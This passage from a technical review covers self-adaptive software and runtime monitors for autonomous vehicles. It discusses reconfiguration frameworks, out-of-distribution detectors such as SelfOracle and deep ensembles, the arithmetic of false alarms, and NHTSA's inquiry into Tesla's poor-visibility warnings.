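The speed cap changes a parameter, a number that the driving software already uses. Changing a parameter is quick and easy to reverse, but it helps only if the existing components can still work at some setting. If the fog thickened until the car could see only 5 metres, the cap would be 5.3 m/s (12 mph), which is dangerously slow on a main road.

The managing system could instead swap a component, for example by replacing a camera-based detector with a radar-based one, which fog affects much less. Silva, Päßler and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, used both kinds of adaptation on an underwater robot that searches for and inspects a pipeline. When the water's visibility changed, the managing system adjusted a parameter, choosing among three altitudes for the robot's search. When a thruster failed, the managing system ruled out the normal arrangement for keeping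 the robot moving and activated a component that recovers thrusters.

*Who Is Responsible?* (Wiedholz, Paintner and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of swapping in ROS 2, a widely used set of tools for connecting the separate programs that run a robot. Besides changing parameters, the paper's managing system can redirect a program's input to a different source, add or remove a program, and restart one.

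Changing a goal goes further than finding a better way to do the same job. A car changes its goal when it abandons its destination to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. Waymo's new priorities for stopped school buses also changed goals, but engineers made and tested that change first. Few researchers would let a car rewrite its goals freely. In a 2017 position paper, *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, Vassev and Hinchey propose limiting adaptation to a fixed range that only people could widen, within which properties such as safety always hold.

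The stated reason for this limit is that software able to revise its own criteria for what counts as a hazard may stop detecting some hazards because they no longer meet those criteria.

### A separate layer or part of the control cycle

Engineers can make the managing system a separate layer or build its functions into the car's cycle of perceiving, planning and acting. Vassev and Hinchey favour a separate layer. It can be much smaller than the driving software, which makes it easier to check, and engineers can replace the driving software without rebuilding the layer. Wiedholz and colleagues similarly argue that applying their system to a new robot mostly requires writing new rules, whereas an earlier system inside the robot's control program required changes to that program.

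The drawback of a separate layer is that it may have too little influence. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, surveyed monitoring designs for automated vehicles and criticised one by Martin Törngren and colleagues for this. In that design, a nominal channel drives the car and a supervisor channel contains a reduced version of the driving functions. The supervisor can switch from one channel to the other, much as in the older Simplex design, but it has no evident means of telling the nominal channel to avoid a particular manoeuvre. A car that has lost its rear sensors could still drive straight ahead normally if its planner knew not to change lanes, so switching to reduced driving would restrict it more than necessary.

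Nolte and colleagues would have the planner take the car's present abilities into account in every decision. Such decisions can take seconds, so a faster fallback layer may also be necessary for critical errors. This seems right. In the fog example, a speed cap can wait until the next planning cycle, but the car must respond at once if its planner stops producing paths.

*Adaptivity and Self-Management in Autonomous Driving*, a conference talk by Czarnecki (2019), described three loops that run on different time scales. Basic control adjusts perception, planning and control to immediate changes such as light and weather. Supervisory control monitors the system's health and the limits of what it can do. Fleet learning lets cars share experience from the road. Waymo's recall corrections resemble the third loop, although people do most of the work. The fog example could belong to either of the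 other two, depending on where engineers put the calculation.

Separation also depends on what the driving software exposes. The managing system can observe the output of each module in a pipeline, but a network that turns camera images directly into steering has far fewer outputs to observe. Even in a modular car, the most important quantities may be impossible to measure while driving. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the probability that the car misses a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The car cannot count the pedestrians it fails to detect, so engineers have to use substitutes, such as the perception model's estimated uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed.

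Their account comes from a German project with four prototype vehicles for urban traffic. Communication between the groups was a central difficulty, and it was often unclear who needed which information about these indicators. They therefore propose a procedure with named roles. Safety engineers work down from hazards, and specialists in each function work up from known faults. Schubert and colleagues also cite a "robot monitor" at the robotaxi company Zoox that keeps an overall assessment of the vehicle's health, and comparable principles at Waymo. They know of no company that has published how it chooses what to measure.

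### Judging whether a detector can be trusted

*MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues, 2023), from Michigan State University, is the most complete design for a vehicle with learned components. It starts with a goal model, a tree with a broad goal at the top, such as navigating safely around a site. Each goal divides into narrower ones, down to goals the software can check from measured values, such as whether the vehicle is far enough from the nearest object. The software combines these checks into one logical expression and evaluates it whenever the vehicle's state changes. If the expression is false, the software selects a stored tactic whose conditions match the failed goals.

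A learned detector is hard to include in such a tree because it gives no direct measure of how well it is working. The group therefore uses a "behaviour oracle", a second neural network that receives the same camera image and predicts how badly the conditions will affect the detector. To train the oracle, a tool called Enlil adds artificial rain, dust or lens flare to ordinary images. It searches for versions that affect the detector in different ways and measures how much each one reduces recall, the share of objects present that the detector finds. The vehicle then responds to the reduction the oracle predicts.

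| Predicted fall in recall | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Little impact | None |
| 5% to under 10% | Degraded | Slow down and keep further from objects |
| 10% or more | Compromised | Halt |

The demonstration used software for a one-fifth-scale rover, 1.1 metres long, on an imagined construction site. In one scenario, a lorry raises a dust cloud near a worker. The oracle places the detector in the "degraded" category, and the goal model is no longer satisfied. The planning step then converts the tactic "be cautious" into two settings of the rover's path planner, its maximum speed and its minimum distance from obstacles. When the dust settles, the software restores the old values. In another scenario, sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the cameras, and the rover halts until the glare passes. The execution step also finds a safe moment for each change so that the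 rover does not, for instance, halt in the middle of a fast turn.

A third scenario deals with goals that are too strict. The rover should have a friction reading of 2 and a tyre pressure of 221 kPa. Under the original goals, any small deviation counts as a failure and may trigger a needless response. The relaxed version scores each reading between 0 and 1:

*u*(friction) = (*f* − 1.5)/0.5 for *f* between 1.5 and 2

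*u*(pressure) = 1 − |*p* − 221|/14

The rover needs both, so the goal holds if the lower score exceeds 0.5. In the example the scores are 0.799 and 0.95, so the rover continues. This scoring avoids false alarms from noisy sensors, but someone has to choose the tolerances and the threshold, and too loose a tolerance hides a real fault.

Pandemic restrictions prevented a full-scale trial at a construction site. The scenarios show that information passes through the loop as intended and the right settings change, but they do not measure how many collisions the loop prevents or how often it stops the rover unnecessarily. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, tested the accuracy of oracles separately on images from two public driving datasets, KITTI and Waymo's.

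A more basic limit is that the oracle is itself a trained network, and its prediction for a kind of interference that Enlil never simulated may be no more reliable than the detector's output. Enlil produces what Langford and colleagues call "known unknowns", conditions that engineers can describe and simulate but whose effect on the detector they do not know in advance.

### Cars with a model of their own abilities

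A different line of work, mostly German, begins with the car's abilities. Nolte and colleagues trace it to Markus Maurer, who argued in 2000 that a vehicle needs a model of itself to react responsibly. Later researchers graphed the abilities that driving requires and how they depend on one another, and attached a measure of quality to each ability. If a camera deteriorates, the graph shows which manoeuvres are affected. Researchers often call such a car "self-aware", meaning only that the software holds explicit models of its own state and can use them to predict what the car can do.

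Nolte and colleagues reject the idea that enough backup parts would make self-adaptive software unnecessary, partly because full duplication is expensive and sensors have physical limits. If every sensor, computer and program had a different kind of backup, a failure would not change what the car could do, and simple voting would be enough to detect it. But the car would still have operating limits, and it would have to judge how close it was to them.

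The car's abilities enter its decisions as a restriction on its options. From all the actions the car was designed to perform, the software removes those that the surroundings make too risky and those that the car's own condition makes too risky. The planner chooses from what remains:

*A*(admissible) = *A*(allowed by surroundings) ∩ *A*(allowed by own condition)

In one example, two automated cars approach an intersection and both intend to go straight on. The first cannot see behind it. It can still go straight on, but it should not brake hard, because a vehicle may be following closely, and it must let a cyclist pass before any right turn. The second cannot see the arm of the intersection to its left, so it must stop. Each car has lost one field of view, but they need different responses because the effect of a fault depends on where the car is and what it is trying to do.

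Nolte and colleagues reasoned through the example but tested nothing on a vehicle or in simulation. The testing they found for the closest related design, a set of MAPE-K loops in Carr's doctoral thesis, was a simple simulated scenario that affected only speed, not steering. The main evidence for this approach is therefore its sound reasoning. On the flooded road in San Antonio, such a restriction could have removed "drive on" from the options once the software flagged the water, if the flag was reliable.

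### Rearranging software after a fault

A car may also have to adapt when one of its own computers fails. Kain (2025), in *Towards a Generic Framework for Extending System Architectures of Autonomous Vehicles*, addresses this with Aptus, a framework whose three layers are modelled on Gat's. The context layer uses the weather, the operating mode and other observations to determine which programs the car needs, how much performance each requires and which need backups. The reconfiguration layer assigns the programs to the available computers. The component layer detects a fault, isolates it, recovers the lost function and then optimises the result.

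Assigning programs to computers is a mathematical problem. Let *x*(*p*, *c*) be 1 if program *p* runs on computer *c* and 0 otherwise. Every required program must run somewhere, a backup must run on a different computer from its original, and the programs on a computer must not exceed its capacity.

Suppose a hypothetical car has three computers, each with 10 units of computing capacity. The first runs object detection (6 units) and planning (4). The second runs a backup of each. The third runs localisation (3), which works out where the car is, and entertainment (4). If the third computer fails, the car has 20 units left but needs 23 for detection, planning, their backups and localisation, even without entertainment. If the context layer drops the requirement for a backup planner, the car needs only 19 units, and localisation can move to the second computer beside the backup detector. The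 car can then continue, perhaps only as far as a safe place to stop.

Engineers could store the answer for a case this small, but 20 programs and five computers allow 5²⁰ possible assignments, about 95 trillion, even before accounting for different weather or combinations of faults. Kain therefore provides two solvers that compute an arrangement while the car is running. One uses integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and is fast. The other uses logical rules and can handle more complicated aims.

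Kain evaluated Aptus on a use-case scenario in which an autonomous vehicle's context changes several times. The scenario illustrates how the parts work together, but it doesn't measure how often such a car would avoid an accident. Aptus decides which programs run where, but even a perfectly placed detector can fail to recognise a line of cones.

### Surprises that nobody planned for

In all these designs, people decide beforehand what the loop can detect and do. The goals and tactics in MoDALAS are fixed when the rover starts. Kain's solvers need a list of programs and their requirements. It is therefore unclear how such a loop can help with unforeseen situations, which it was added to handle. Vassev and Hinchey find it hard to imagine a human-built system that adapts to all unforeseen situations, because these are the ones its builders did not think of. Builders can list the surprises they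 foresee, but they cannot know whether the list is complete, and the number of possible situations may be close to infinite.

Industrial practice supports the objection. *Software variability in service robotics* found that both robot companies it examined use adaptation rules whose conditions developers define before the robot runs. An interviewee at one, PAL Robotics, said that rules written directly into the code can become too numerous to manage. A managing system built this way could have the same long tail of missing cases as the driving software it is meant to protect.

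The simplest reply is that a response can work for causes nobody listed. Vassev and Hinchey suggest that a system should deal with classes of behaviour instead of individual ones, by finding the class closest to the present need and choosing a behaviour from it. The fog calculation already works this way, because it uses the car's range and has no term for fog. Smoke, spray or a swarm of insects on the lens would produce the same speed cap if the car noticed its shorter range. A car has far fewer useful actions (slow down, leave more room, change lane, stop, ask for help) than reasons to take them.

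This works well for surprises that show up in something the car measures. It works much less well for cases like the school buses and the police officer's hand signal, because no class of response helps if the analysis step finds nothing wrong.

### Choosing a remedy while running

The system can also search for a remedy when trouble occurs. Wiedholz and colleagues observe that most self-adaptive robots have one fixed response for each kind of trouble. This approach fails when one symptom has several possible causes that need different remedies. For example, a model that labels each part of a camera image may become uncertain because the cameras are misaligned, because the image is poor, or because software meant to improve poor images is still running on good ones. One fault can also produce several symptoms. If a camera fails, every program that depends on it may report trouble, and a robot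 with fixed responses might try to repair all of them.

Their rules therefore give each symptom a level of urgency and several candidate strategies. For each strategy, designers estimate the probability of success *p*, as a percentage, and the delay *i* before it takes effect. The planner tries the cheapest strategy first, where

cost = (100 − *p*)/100 + *i*/*i*(max)

and *i*(max) is the longest delay in the rule set. For the uncertain image model, realigning the cameras has an estimated 80% chance of success and a delay of 2 steps of the loop, and switching on image enhancement has a 10% chance and a delay of 5. If 5 were the longest delay, the costs would be 0.6 and 1.9, so the planner would realign first. If the symptom persists, the planner moves on to another strategy. It also keeps a map of which programs depend on which, and it holds back from adjusting a program while one that feeds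 it has an equally or more urgent problem.

They tested this on a robot's image-processing software by injecting three faults at once, running each of eight versions of the planner 162 times. The version without the dependency map, urgency levels or delays resolved 0.71 faults per strategy it tried, and the full version resolved 0.79. Unnecessary restarts fell from 1.01 to 0.07 per run. The designers' estimated probabilities did not match how often the faults occurred in the test, so the method seems to tolerate rough guesses.

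In both versions, however, the image model produced no new output for about 5 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres in that time. Trying one remedy after another may suit an underwater robot that can wait, but a car could do it only if something else were already keeping it safe.

Wiedholz and colleagues also ran their system on the pipeline task that Silva and colleagues had used. When a low battery was added as a third problem, their system found the pipeline in 83 seconds on average, compared with 93 for ROSA. The comparison may favor their system, because they discarded seven of its runs with unusually long search times before comparing the rest with published averages.

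The objection still partly applies to both Wiedholz's planner and Kain's solvers. Wiedholz and colleagues say that a symptom can trigger a rule only if designers knew of it and wrote it down, which might require an exhaustive analysis of possible faults. They also designed the image-processing test so that one of the listed strategies could resolve each fault. Kain's solvers can produce an arrangement that no engineer has considered, but they still combine known programs under known requirements. Searching while the car is running extends the range of combinations it can handle without giving it any ability it lacks.

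Learning could in principle extend the list. Wiedholz and colleagues plan to update their success probabilities from experience, and Vassev and Hinchey expect learning to help match new needs to known classes of behaviour. But a system can learn from outcomes only if they recur and it can reliably tell which were good. Vassev and Hinchey describe a spam filter that detects a user deleting messages after reading them and starts blocking messages the user wanted. A car could make the same kind of mistake if it drove too fast through fog several times, met no obstacles, and raised its speed cap. A single car will almost never have a second example of a surprise that occurs once in a billion miles. A fleet will have more examples, but only after one of its cars has met the surprise.

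## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The most general way to build a managing system's monitoring step is to use a runtime monitor that compares incoming sensor data with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ markedly. It needs examples of normal driving and a way to measure how much a new camera image differs from them, but it doesn't need a list of foreseen hazards.

### Rebuilding the camera image

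*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco et al., 2019) introduced SelfOracle, a monitor that later researchers often compare with their own. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train the network only on images from normal driving. The code is too short to hold every pixel, so the network has to rely on regularities, such as where the road and sky usually are. In heavy rain at night, those regularities no longer hold, and the rebuilt image is poor.

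SelfOracle compares each image *x* with its rebuilt version *x*′ and averages the squared differences over all pixels:

*e* = (1/*WHC*) Σ (*x* − *x*′)²

*W* and *H* are the width and height in pixels, and *C* is the number of colour channels. To find out which errors are abnormally large, SelfOracle collects the errors from normal driving and fits a gamma distribution to them. This is a lopsided bell curve that covers only positive numbers:

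*f*(*e*) = [βᵅ / Γ(α)] · *e*ᵅ⁻¹ · exp(−β*e*)

Here α sets the curve's shape, β sets its scale, and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. If the error at each pixel roughly follows a normal distribution, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma distribution. For one set of normal images, the best fit was α = 15 and β = 392, which gives an average error of 15/392, or 0.038.

An engineer then chooses an acceptable false alarm rate ε, the share of harmless moments at which the monitor may raise an alarm. SelfOracle, which needs no examples of failures, sets the threshold θ so that only that share of normal errors lies above it. In other words, *F*(θ) = 1 − ε, where *F* is the cumulative form of the fitted curve. For the values above, the threshold is about 0.056 at a 5% rate and about 0.065 at a 1% rate.

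A flash of sunlight can push the error over the threshold for a single frame and do no harm. SelfOracle therefore compares the threshold with the average error over the last *k* frames:

*s*ₜ = (*e*ₜ₋₁ + … + *e*ₜ₋ₖ) / *k*

The alarm sounds when this average passes θ, so it responds to a sustained rise in error and ignores most brief jumps.

Averaging the error over the whole image can hide a small unfamiliar object. If the object fills 1% of the image and the error there is ten times the usual 0.038, the overall error rises only to about 0.042, well below either threshold. Rain that raises the error everywhere by 75% takes it to 0.067 and sets off the alarm. This kind of monitor is therefore much better at detecting changes in weather and light than a small, strange object in the road.

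### The 2020 study

The group tested SelfOracle in the Udacity simulator, a game-like program with closed tracks. Three neural networks that steer from camera images each drove on three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 two-lap simulations at up to 30 mph. One condition was the sunny weather of the training data. The others added a day and night cycle, rain, snow or fog, alone or combined, and their intensity varied over 60 seconds. The monitor succeeded only if it raised its alarm during a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car hit something or left the road.

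The paper's main result is that SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures up to 6 seconds ahead, with 1% false alarms in normal conditions. The detailed results for its best-known version, a variational autoencoder, show that these figures come from different settings.

| Chosen false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms on altered tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
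| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The 6-second figure should also be treated with caution, as Stocco and Calzana acknowledge. The simulator worsened the weather gradually, so signs of trouble appeared long before the car failed. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van gives no such warning. The study shows that the threshold works roughly as designed in familiar conditions, and that SelfOracle clearly outperformed DeepRoad, an earlier method that predicted 33% of failures at the looser setting.

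### Asking several networks

SelfOracle is trained on the same images as the driving network but never examines the network itself, so it cannot determine whether the network performs well or badly in rain. Another approach estimates model uncertainty by obtaining several outputs from the driving network for the same image and measuring how much they differ.

Monte Carlo dropout obtains these answers from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on and process the same image *T* times, each pass uses a different set of active weights ωₜ and gives a slightly different steering angle *f*(*x*, ωₜ). The mean serves as the prediction and the variance as the measure of uncertainty:

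μ = (1/*T*) Σ *f*(*x*, ωₜ)

σ² = (1/*T*) Σ (*f*(*x*, ωₜ) − μ)²

A deep ensemble uses *N* separate networks instead. Engineers train them on the same data from different random starting weights and average their predictions:

*p*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ *p*ₙ(*y*|*x*, ωₙ)

The variance of their answers again measures the uncertainty. In an invented example, five networks output steering angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees on a sunny bend. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.06. In snow they output −5, 0, 2, 5 and 8 degrees. The mean is still 2, but the standard deviation is 4.4, and a monitor with a suitable threshold would raise an alarm. A planner can also use such disagreement to choose a more cautious path.

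The networks agree on the sunny bend because the training data largely determines their outputs there. On unfamiliar images, they may agree or disagree. De Haan and colleagues' example of the dashboard brake light shows how they could agree on a wrong answer. If an ensemble were trained on that video, all five networks would probably learn the same bad rule and agree with high confidence.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares both methods with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, an earlier monitor. ThirdEye computes a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the driving network's steering and turns it into a score. The version tested in the paper scores how the map changes from one image to the next.

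They used the Udacity simulator again, with 265 failures in three groups. One group had extreme changes of light and weather, another had milder rain, fog or snow, and the third had sunny weather but faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced into the driving network. The figures below are averages over the three groups and over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

| Monitor | Failures predicted | Alarms that were correct | Time per image |
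|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | About 105 times as long as a deep ensemble |

The small ensemble was more accurate and faster than SelfOracle. Its five networks needed less computing than SelfOracle's one autoencoder because the driving network, DAVE-2, takes up only 4.7 MB. Even 50 copies needed only 1.37 GB of memory in total, while ThirdEye needed 7.3 GB and SelfOracle 27.6 GB. Five copies of a present-day planner would put a much heavier load on a car's computer.

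The 50-network ensemble predicted every failure one second ahead but only 84% of them three seconds ahead. Earlier work in this simulator found that roughly three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. The test also included only one normal simulation for each group, which is too little driving to reveal a rare false alarm.

### Newer monitors and real images

Researchers have since moved beyond small lane-keeping networks. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) replaced the autoencoder with vision foundation models, large networks that other developers had already trained on huge and varied image collections. Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, or feature vector, that describes its content. In the simplest version of the monitor, engineers average the vectors of all the training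 images to get *f̄* and measure how closely the vector *f* of a new image points in the same direction:

*c* = (*f* · *f̄*) / (‖*f*‖ ‖*f̄*‖)

An image whose score *c* falls below a threshold counts as unfamiliar. More elaborate versions estimate the density of training images around the new vector.

The group tested four such models on 12 real and synthetic datasets. They looked for unfamiliar objects, such as real hazards on a road, and unfamiliar conditions, such as fog added to ordinary street scenes. The new monitors outperformed existing detection methods. Keser and colleagues explain that autoencoders trained on limited data usually fail to capture enough of what an image contains. They also filtered out the images with the worst scores, and a perception network made fewer errors on the rest. The scores are therefore related to risk, although a moving car cannot skip difficult images.

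Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) put a price on skipping in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They took three networks trained on the Cityscapes street images to label every pixel as road, person, car and so on. For each pixel they computed the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's output *o* lies from the average output μ for that class, relative to the normal spread *S*:

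*d* = √[(*o* − μ) *S*⁻¹ (*o* − μ)ᵀ]

Rejecting pixels with a large distance sharply reduced the error, even on images from other datasets and countries, but it left less of each image labelled. The study's example safety requirement was at most 15% error with at least half of the pixels still labelled. A network could meet that requirement and still leave the planner without usable labels for half the scene.

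It is also now less clear that a monitor benefits from access to a network's internal signals. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained monitors to predict when VAD, an end-to-end planner, would plan a path with a large error. The score was AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5. A monitor that read the planner's internal signals scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. The result was similar for a network that draws lane maps, with 0.780 for internal signals and 0.825 for outputs alone.

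This weakens the assumption behind ThirdEye that looking inside a network must reveal more. It also suggests that a monitor can score well by detecting difficult moments, such as fast turns, without detecting anything unfamiliar. It does not contradict the good results for deep ensembles, which measure disagreement between networks rather than internal signals.

Performance can drop sharply in traffic. *EvoEye* (2026), which is mainly about monitors of the full driving system, also tested an autoencoder inspired by SelfOracle, using Baidu's Apollo driving software in the CARLA simulator. When other cars cut in on a highway, the autoencoder and two rule-based indicators each scored at most 7.5% on F1, which is high only if a monitor catches most dangers and most of its alarms are right. The autoencoder read messages between software modules instead of camera images, so this was not a direct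 test of SelfOracle. Still, a car cutting in is an ordinary event, and there is little reason to expect a detector of unusual data to react to it.

### Counting the false alarms

Even a monitor with a very low false alarm rate may raise false alarms often enough to be a nuisance in daily use. If it checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, it raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes on average, assuming the images are independent.

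Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so false alarms come in runs. If an odd shadow typically keeps the alarm on for five seconds, or 50 frames, the same per-frame rate gives one false episode about every 14 hours. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week at an average of 25 mph would then have about 5,800 false alarms a week, compared with about 290,000 if each lasted a single frame. A per-frame rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how long each alarm lasts.

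When failures are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one moment in 100,000 comes just before a failure, and that a monitor has SelfOracle's headline figures, detecting 77% of these moments and raising false alarms at 1% of the others. Out of 10 million moments, 100 precede a failure. The monitor would raise alarms at 77 of them, along with about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,300 would be correct.

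With the figures SelfOracle achieved together in normal conditions, about one alarm in 6,000 would be correct at the looser setting and one in 360 at the stricter one. In the simulator, the share at the looser setting was much higher on the altered tracks, at 28%, because about one in 17 of the windows counted there preceded a failure. The precision figures for deep ensembles also depend on the mix of failures and normal driving, so they don't apply to public roads.

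At 77% detection, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 130,000 for half of all alarms to be correct. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 390,000 harmless moments without a false alarm, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths. If each moment lasts three seconds, that is 325 hours of driving. A few laps of a simulated track are far too short, but a large robotaxi fleet drives that much in about an hour. In practice, the test would need more driving, because moments from one evening in one city are not independent.

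Image benchmarks often allow far higher false-alarm rates. One measure that Keser and colleagues use sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, so the monitor wrongly flags one in 20. At ten images a second, that is a false alarm every two seconds on average.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the car responds to them. A car could slow down slightly many times a day without much harm, even if nearly all the alarms were false, but it could not safely stop in a freeway lane that often.

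### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can raise far fewer false alarms if it accumulates evidence over many frames. Two recent designs do this when monitoring forecasts of other road users' paths. The true path becomes visible moments after each forecast, so the monitor can compute the error directly, without access to the network's internals.

The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let *f* be the distribution of errors in normal conditions and *g* the distribution after conditions have changed. The monitor keeps a running total:

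*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log[*g*(*e*ₜ) / *f*(*e*ₜ)])

An error more typical of changed conditions raises the total, and one more typical of normal conditions lowers it, though never below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit *h*. By a standard result, the average time to a false alarm is at least exp(*h*) frames, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to *h*. If errors follow a normal distribution, arrive ten times a second, and rise by one standard deviation when conditions change, the total grows by an average of 0.5 per frame after the change.

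| Limit *h* | Approximate delay before a correct alarm | Average time to a false alarm, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 second | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 2 seconds | 37 minutes |
| 15 | 3 seconds | 91 hours |

Each additional second of waiting makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. The wait is well worth it when conditions deteriorate slowly, as in thickening fog, but not when the car has only two seconds to react. At 20 m/s, a car travels 40 metres further before the alarm with the limit at 15 than with the limit at 5. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central design choice and uses a single parameter to set how strictly the monitor controls false alarms.

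These guarantees assume that normal errors follow the same distribution and do not depend on one another. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that this assumption did not hold on several real driving datasets. Errors switched between a low and a high mode as the traffic changed. A fixed threshold suited to the low mode would raise false alarms in the high mode, and one suited to the high mode would miss real changes in the low mode. The proposed monitor estimates which mode is active and adjusts its threshold, which adds a delay of one time step.

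### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not detect danger perfectly, because some unfamiliar images are harmless. A lorry painted with a jungle scene may resemble nothing in the training data, but the car only has to follow it at a normal distance. SelfOracle's false alarm rate rose from 4.6% to 11.9% on the altered tracks partly because the driving networks handled the unfamiliar rain or dusk much of the time.

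The opposite error, a missed failure, is more worrying. In Grewal and colleagues' runs with faulty networks, the car left the road in sunny weather on the familiar track. SelfOracle predicted 82% of these failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, probably because the images became strange only once the car had begun to drift out of its lane. The 50-network ensemble predicted 81% three seconds ahead.

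However, an ensemble can't help when the fault is outside the networks it compares, as it probably was with Waymo's school buses and the police officer's hand signal. More training data would have made both scenes look more familiar without making the cars respond more safely.

Unfamiliarity is still useful evidence, because Keser and colleagues' filtering experiment shows that perception errors are more common on unfamiliar images. It is reasonable, for example, for a car to slow down when it first encounters snow. A monitor could weigh the unfamiliarity score together with what the car is about to do, since an unfamiliar object beside the road matters less than one in the planned path.

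### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

Millions of cars already carry a narrower monitor, which checks whether their cameras have a clear enough view. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. A human must watch the road and take over when necessary, so the monitor has to warn that person in time. Tesla introduced the monitor when the company began to phase out radar in mid-2021.

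NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024. The agency's findings, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), concern nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

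Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA extended the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles and added six more crashes for review. The agency had doubts about both the original monitor and the updated one. This stage, an engineering analysis, is required before the agency can seek a recall (Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026)).

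A detection rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes. The sample leaves out occasions when the monitor warned a driver in time and no crash followed, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may also have left out some crashes. But glare, fog and dust are common, and engineers built a monitor specifically for them, so unforeseen conditions can't explain its failures.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the monitor, along with their thresholds and the time between an obstruction first appearing and the alert (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). These figures would resolve much of the uncertainty. NHTSA also asked what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected detection. Raising a threshold would reduce false braking and make alerts later or rarer, but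 the letter does not establish that Tesla did this. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and what tests Tesla ran on drivers' ability to respond. A silent message does little for a driver who is not looking. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, in October 2026, its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on (Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*). Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

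## Predicting failures from the whole driving system

A monitor that checks the camera images can miss failures that arise later in the driving software. A car can crash even when every image looks normal, because several modules each make a small error or two modules produce conflicting descriptions of the same scene. In Tempe, the perception module tracked an object moving towards the car's lane while the prediction module forecast that it would stay out of the car's path. Some newer monitors therefore use the modules' outputs and learn which combinations tend to come before a crash.

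### Small errors that add up

Suppose a car at 15 m/s (34 mph) is following another that starts to brake, and the planner brakes to stop 5 metres behind it. The perception module places the car ahead 2 metres further away than it is. The prediction module assumes the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s², but it brakes at 5.5 m/s² and stops in 2.05 metres less (15²/10 − 15²/11). The control module applies the brakes 0.1 seconds late, so the following car travels another 1.5 metres before slowing. Any one of these errors alone would leave a gap of about 3 metres or more. Together they add up to 5.55 metres, and the cars collide unless the planner corrects in time.

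Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, examined how often a failure comes from a single module. They ran two existing testing tools on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in simulation. In 47 of the 98 failures found by one tool and 190 of the 265 found by the other, they could not attribute the failure to errors in one module alone. These counts depend on how large a deviation counts as an error. Most module errors also did not lead to a failure, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every module error would usually be wrong. An error of 0.1 metres in the planned path led to a failure about 3% of the time, and an error of 0.5 metres did so 31% of the time.

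A seemingly trivial error can make a driving system fail. *ROCAS* (2024) traces one simulated crash of Baidu's Apollo driving software to another car's speed of 0.98. The prediction module treated the car as stationary because its speed was below 0.99. *EMPERROR* (2024) imitates the mistakes of three modern camera-based object detectors and shows that even minor, plausible ones can make a planner trained on human driving behave unsafely.

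### Signals and labels in EvoEye

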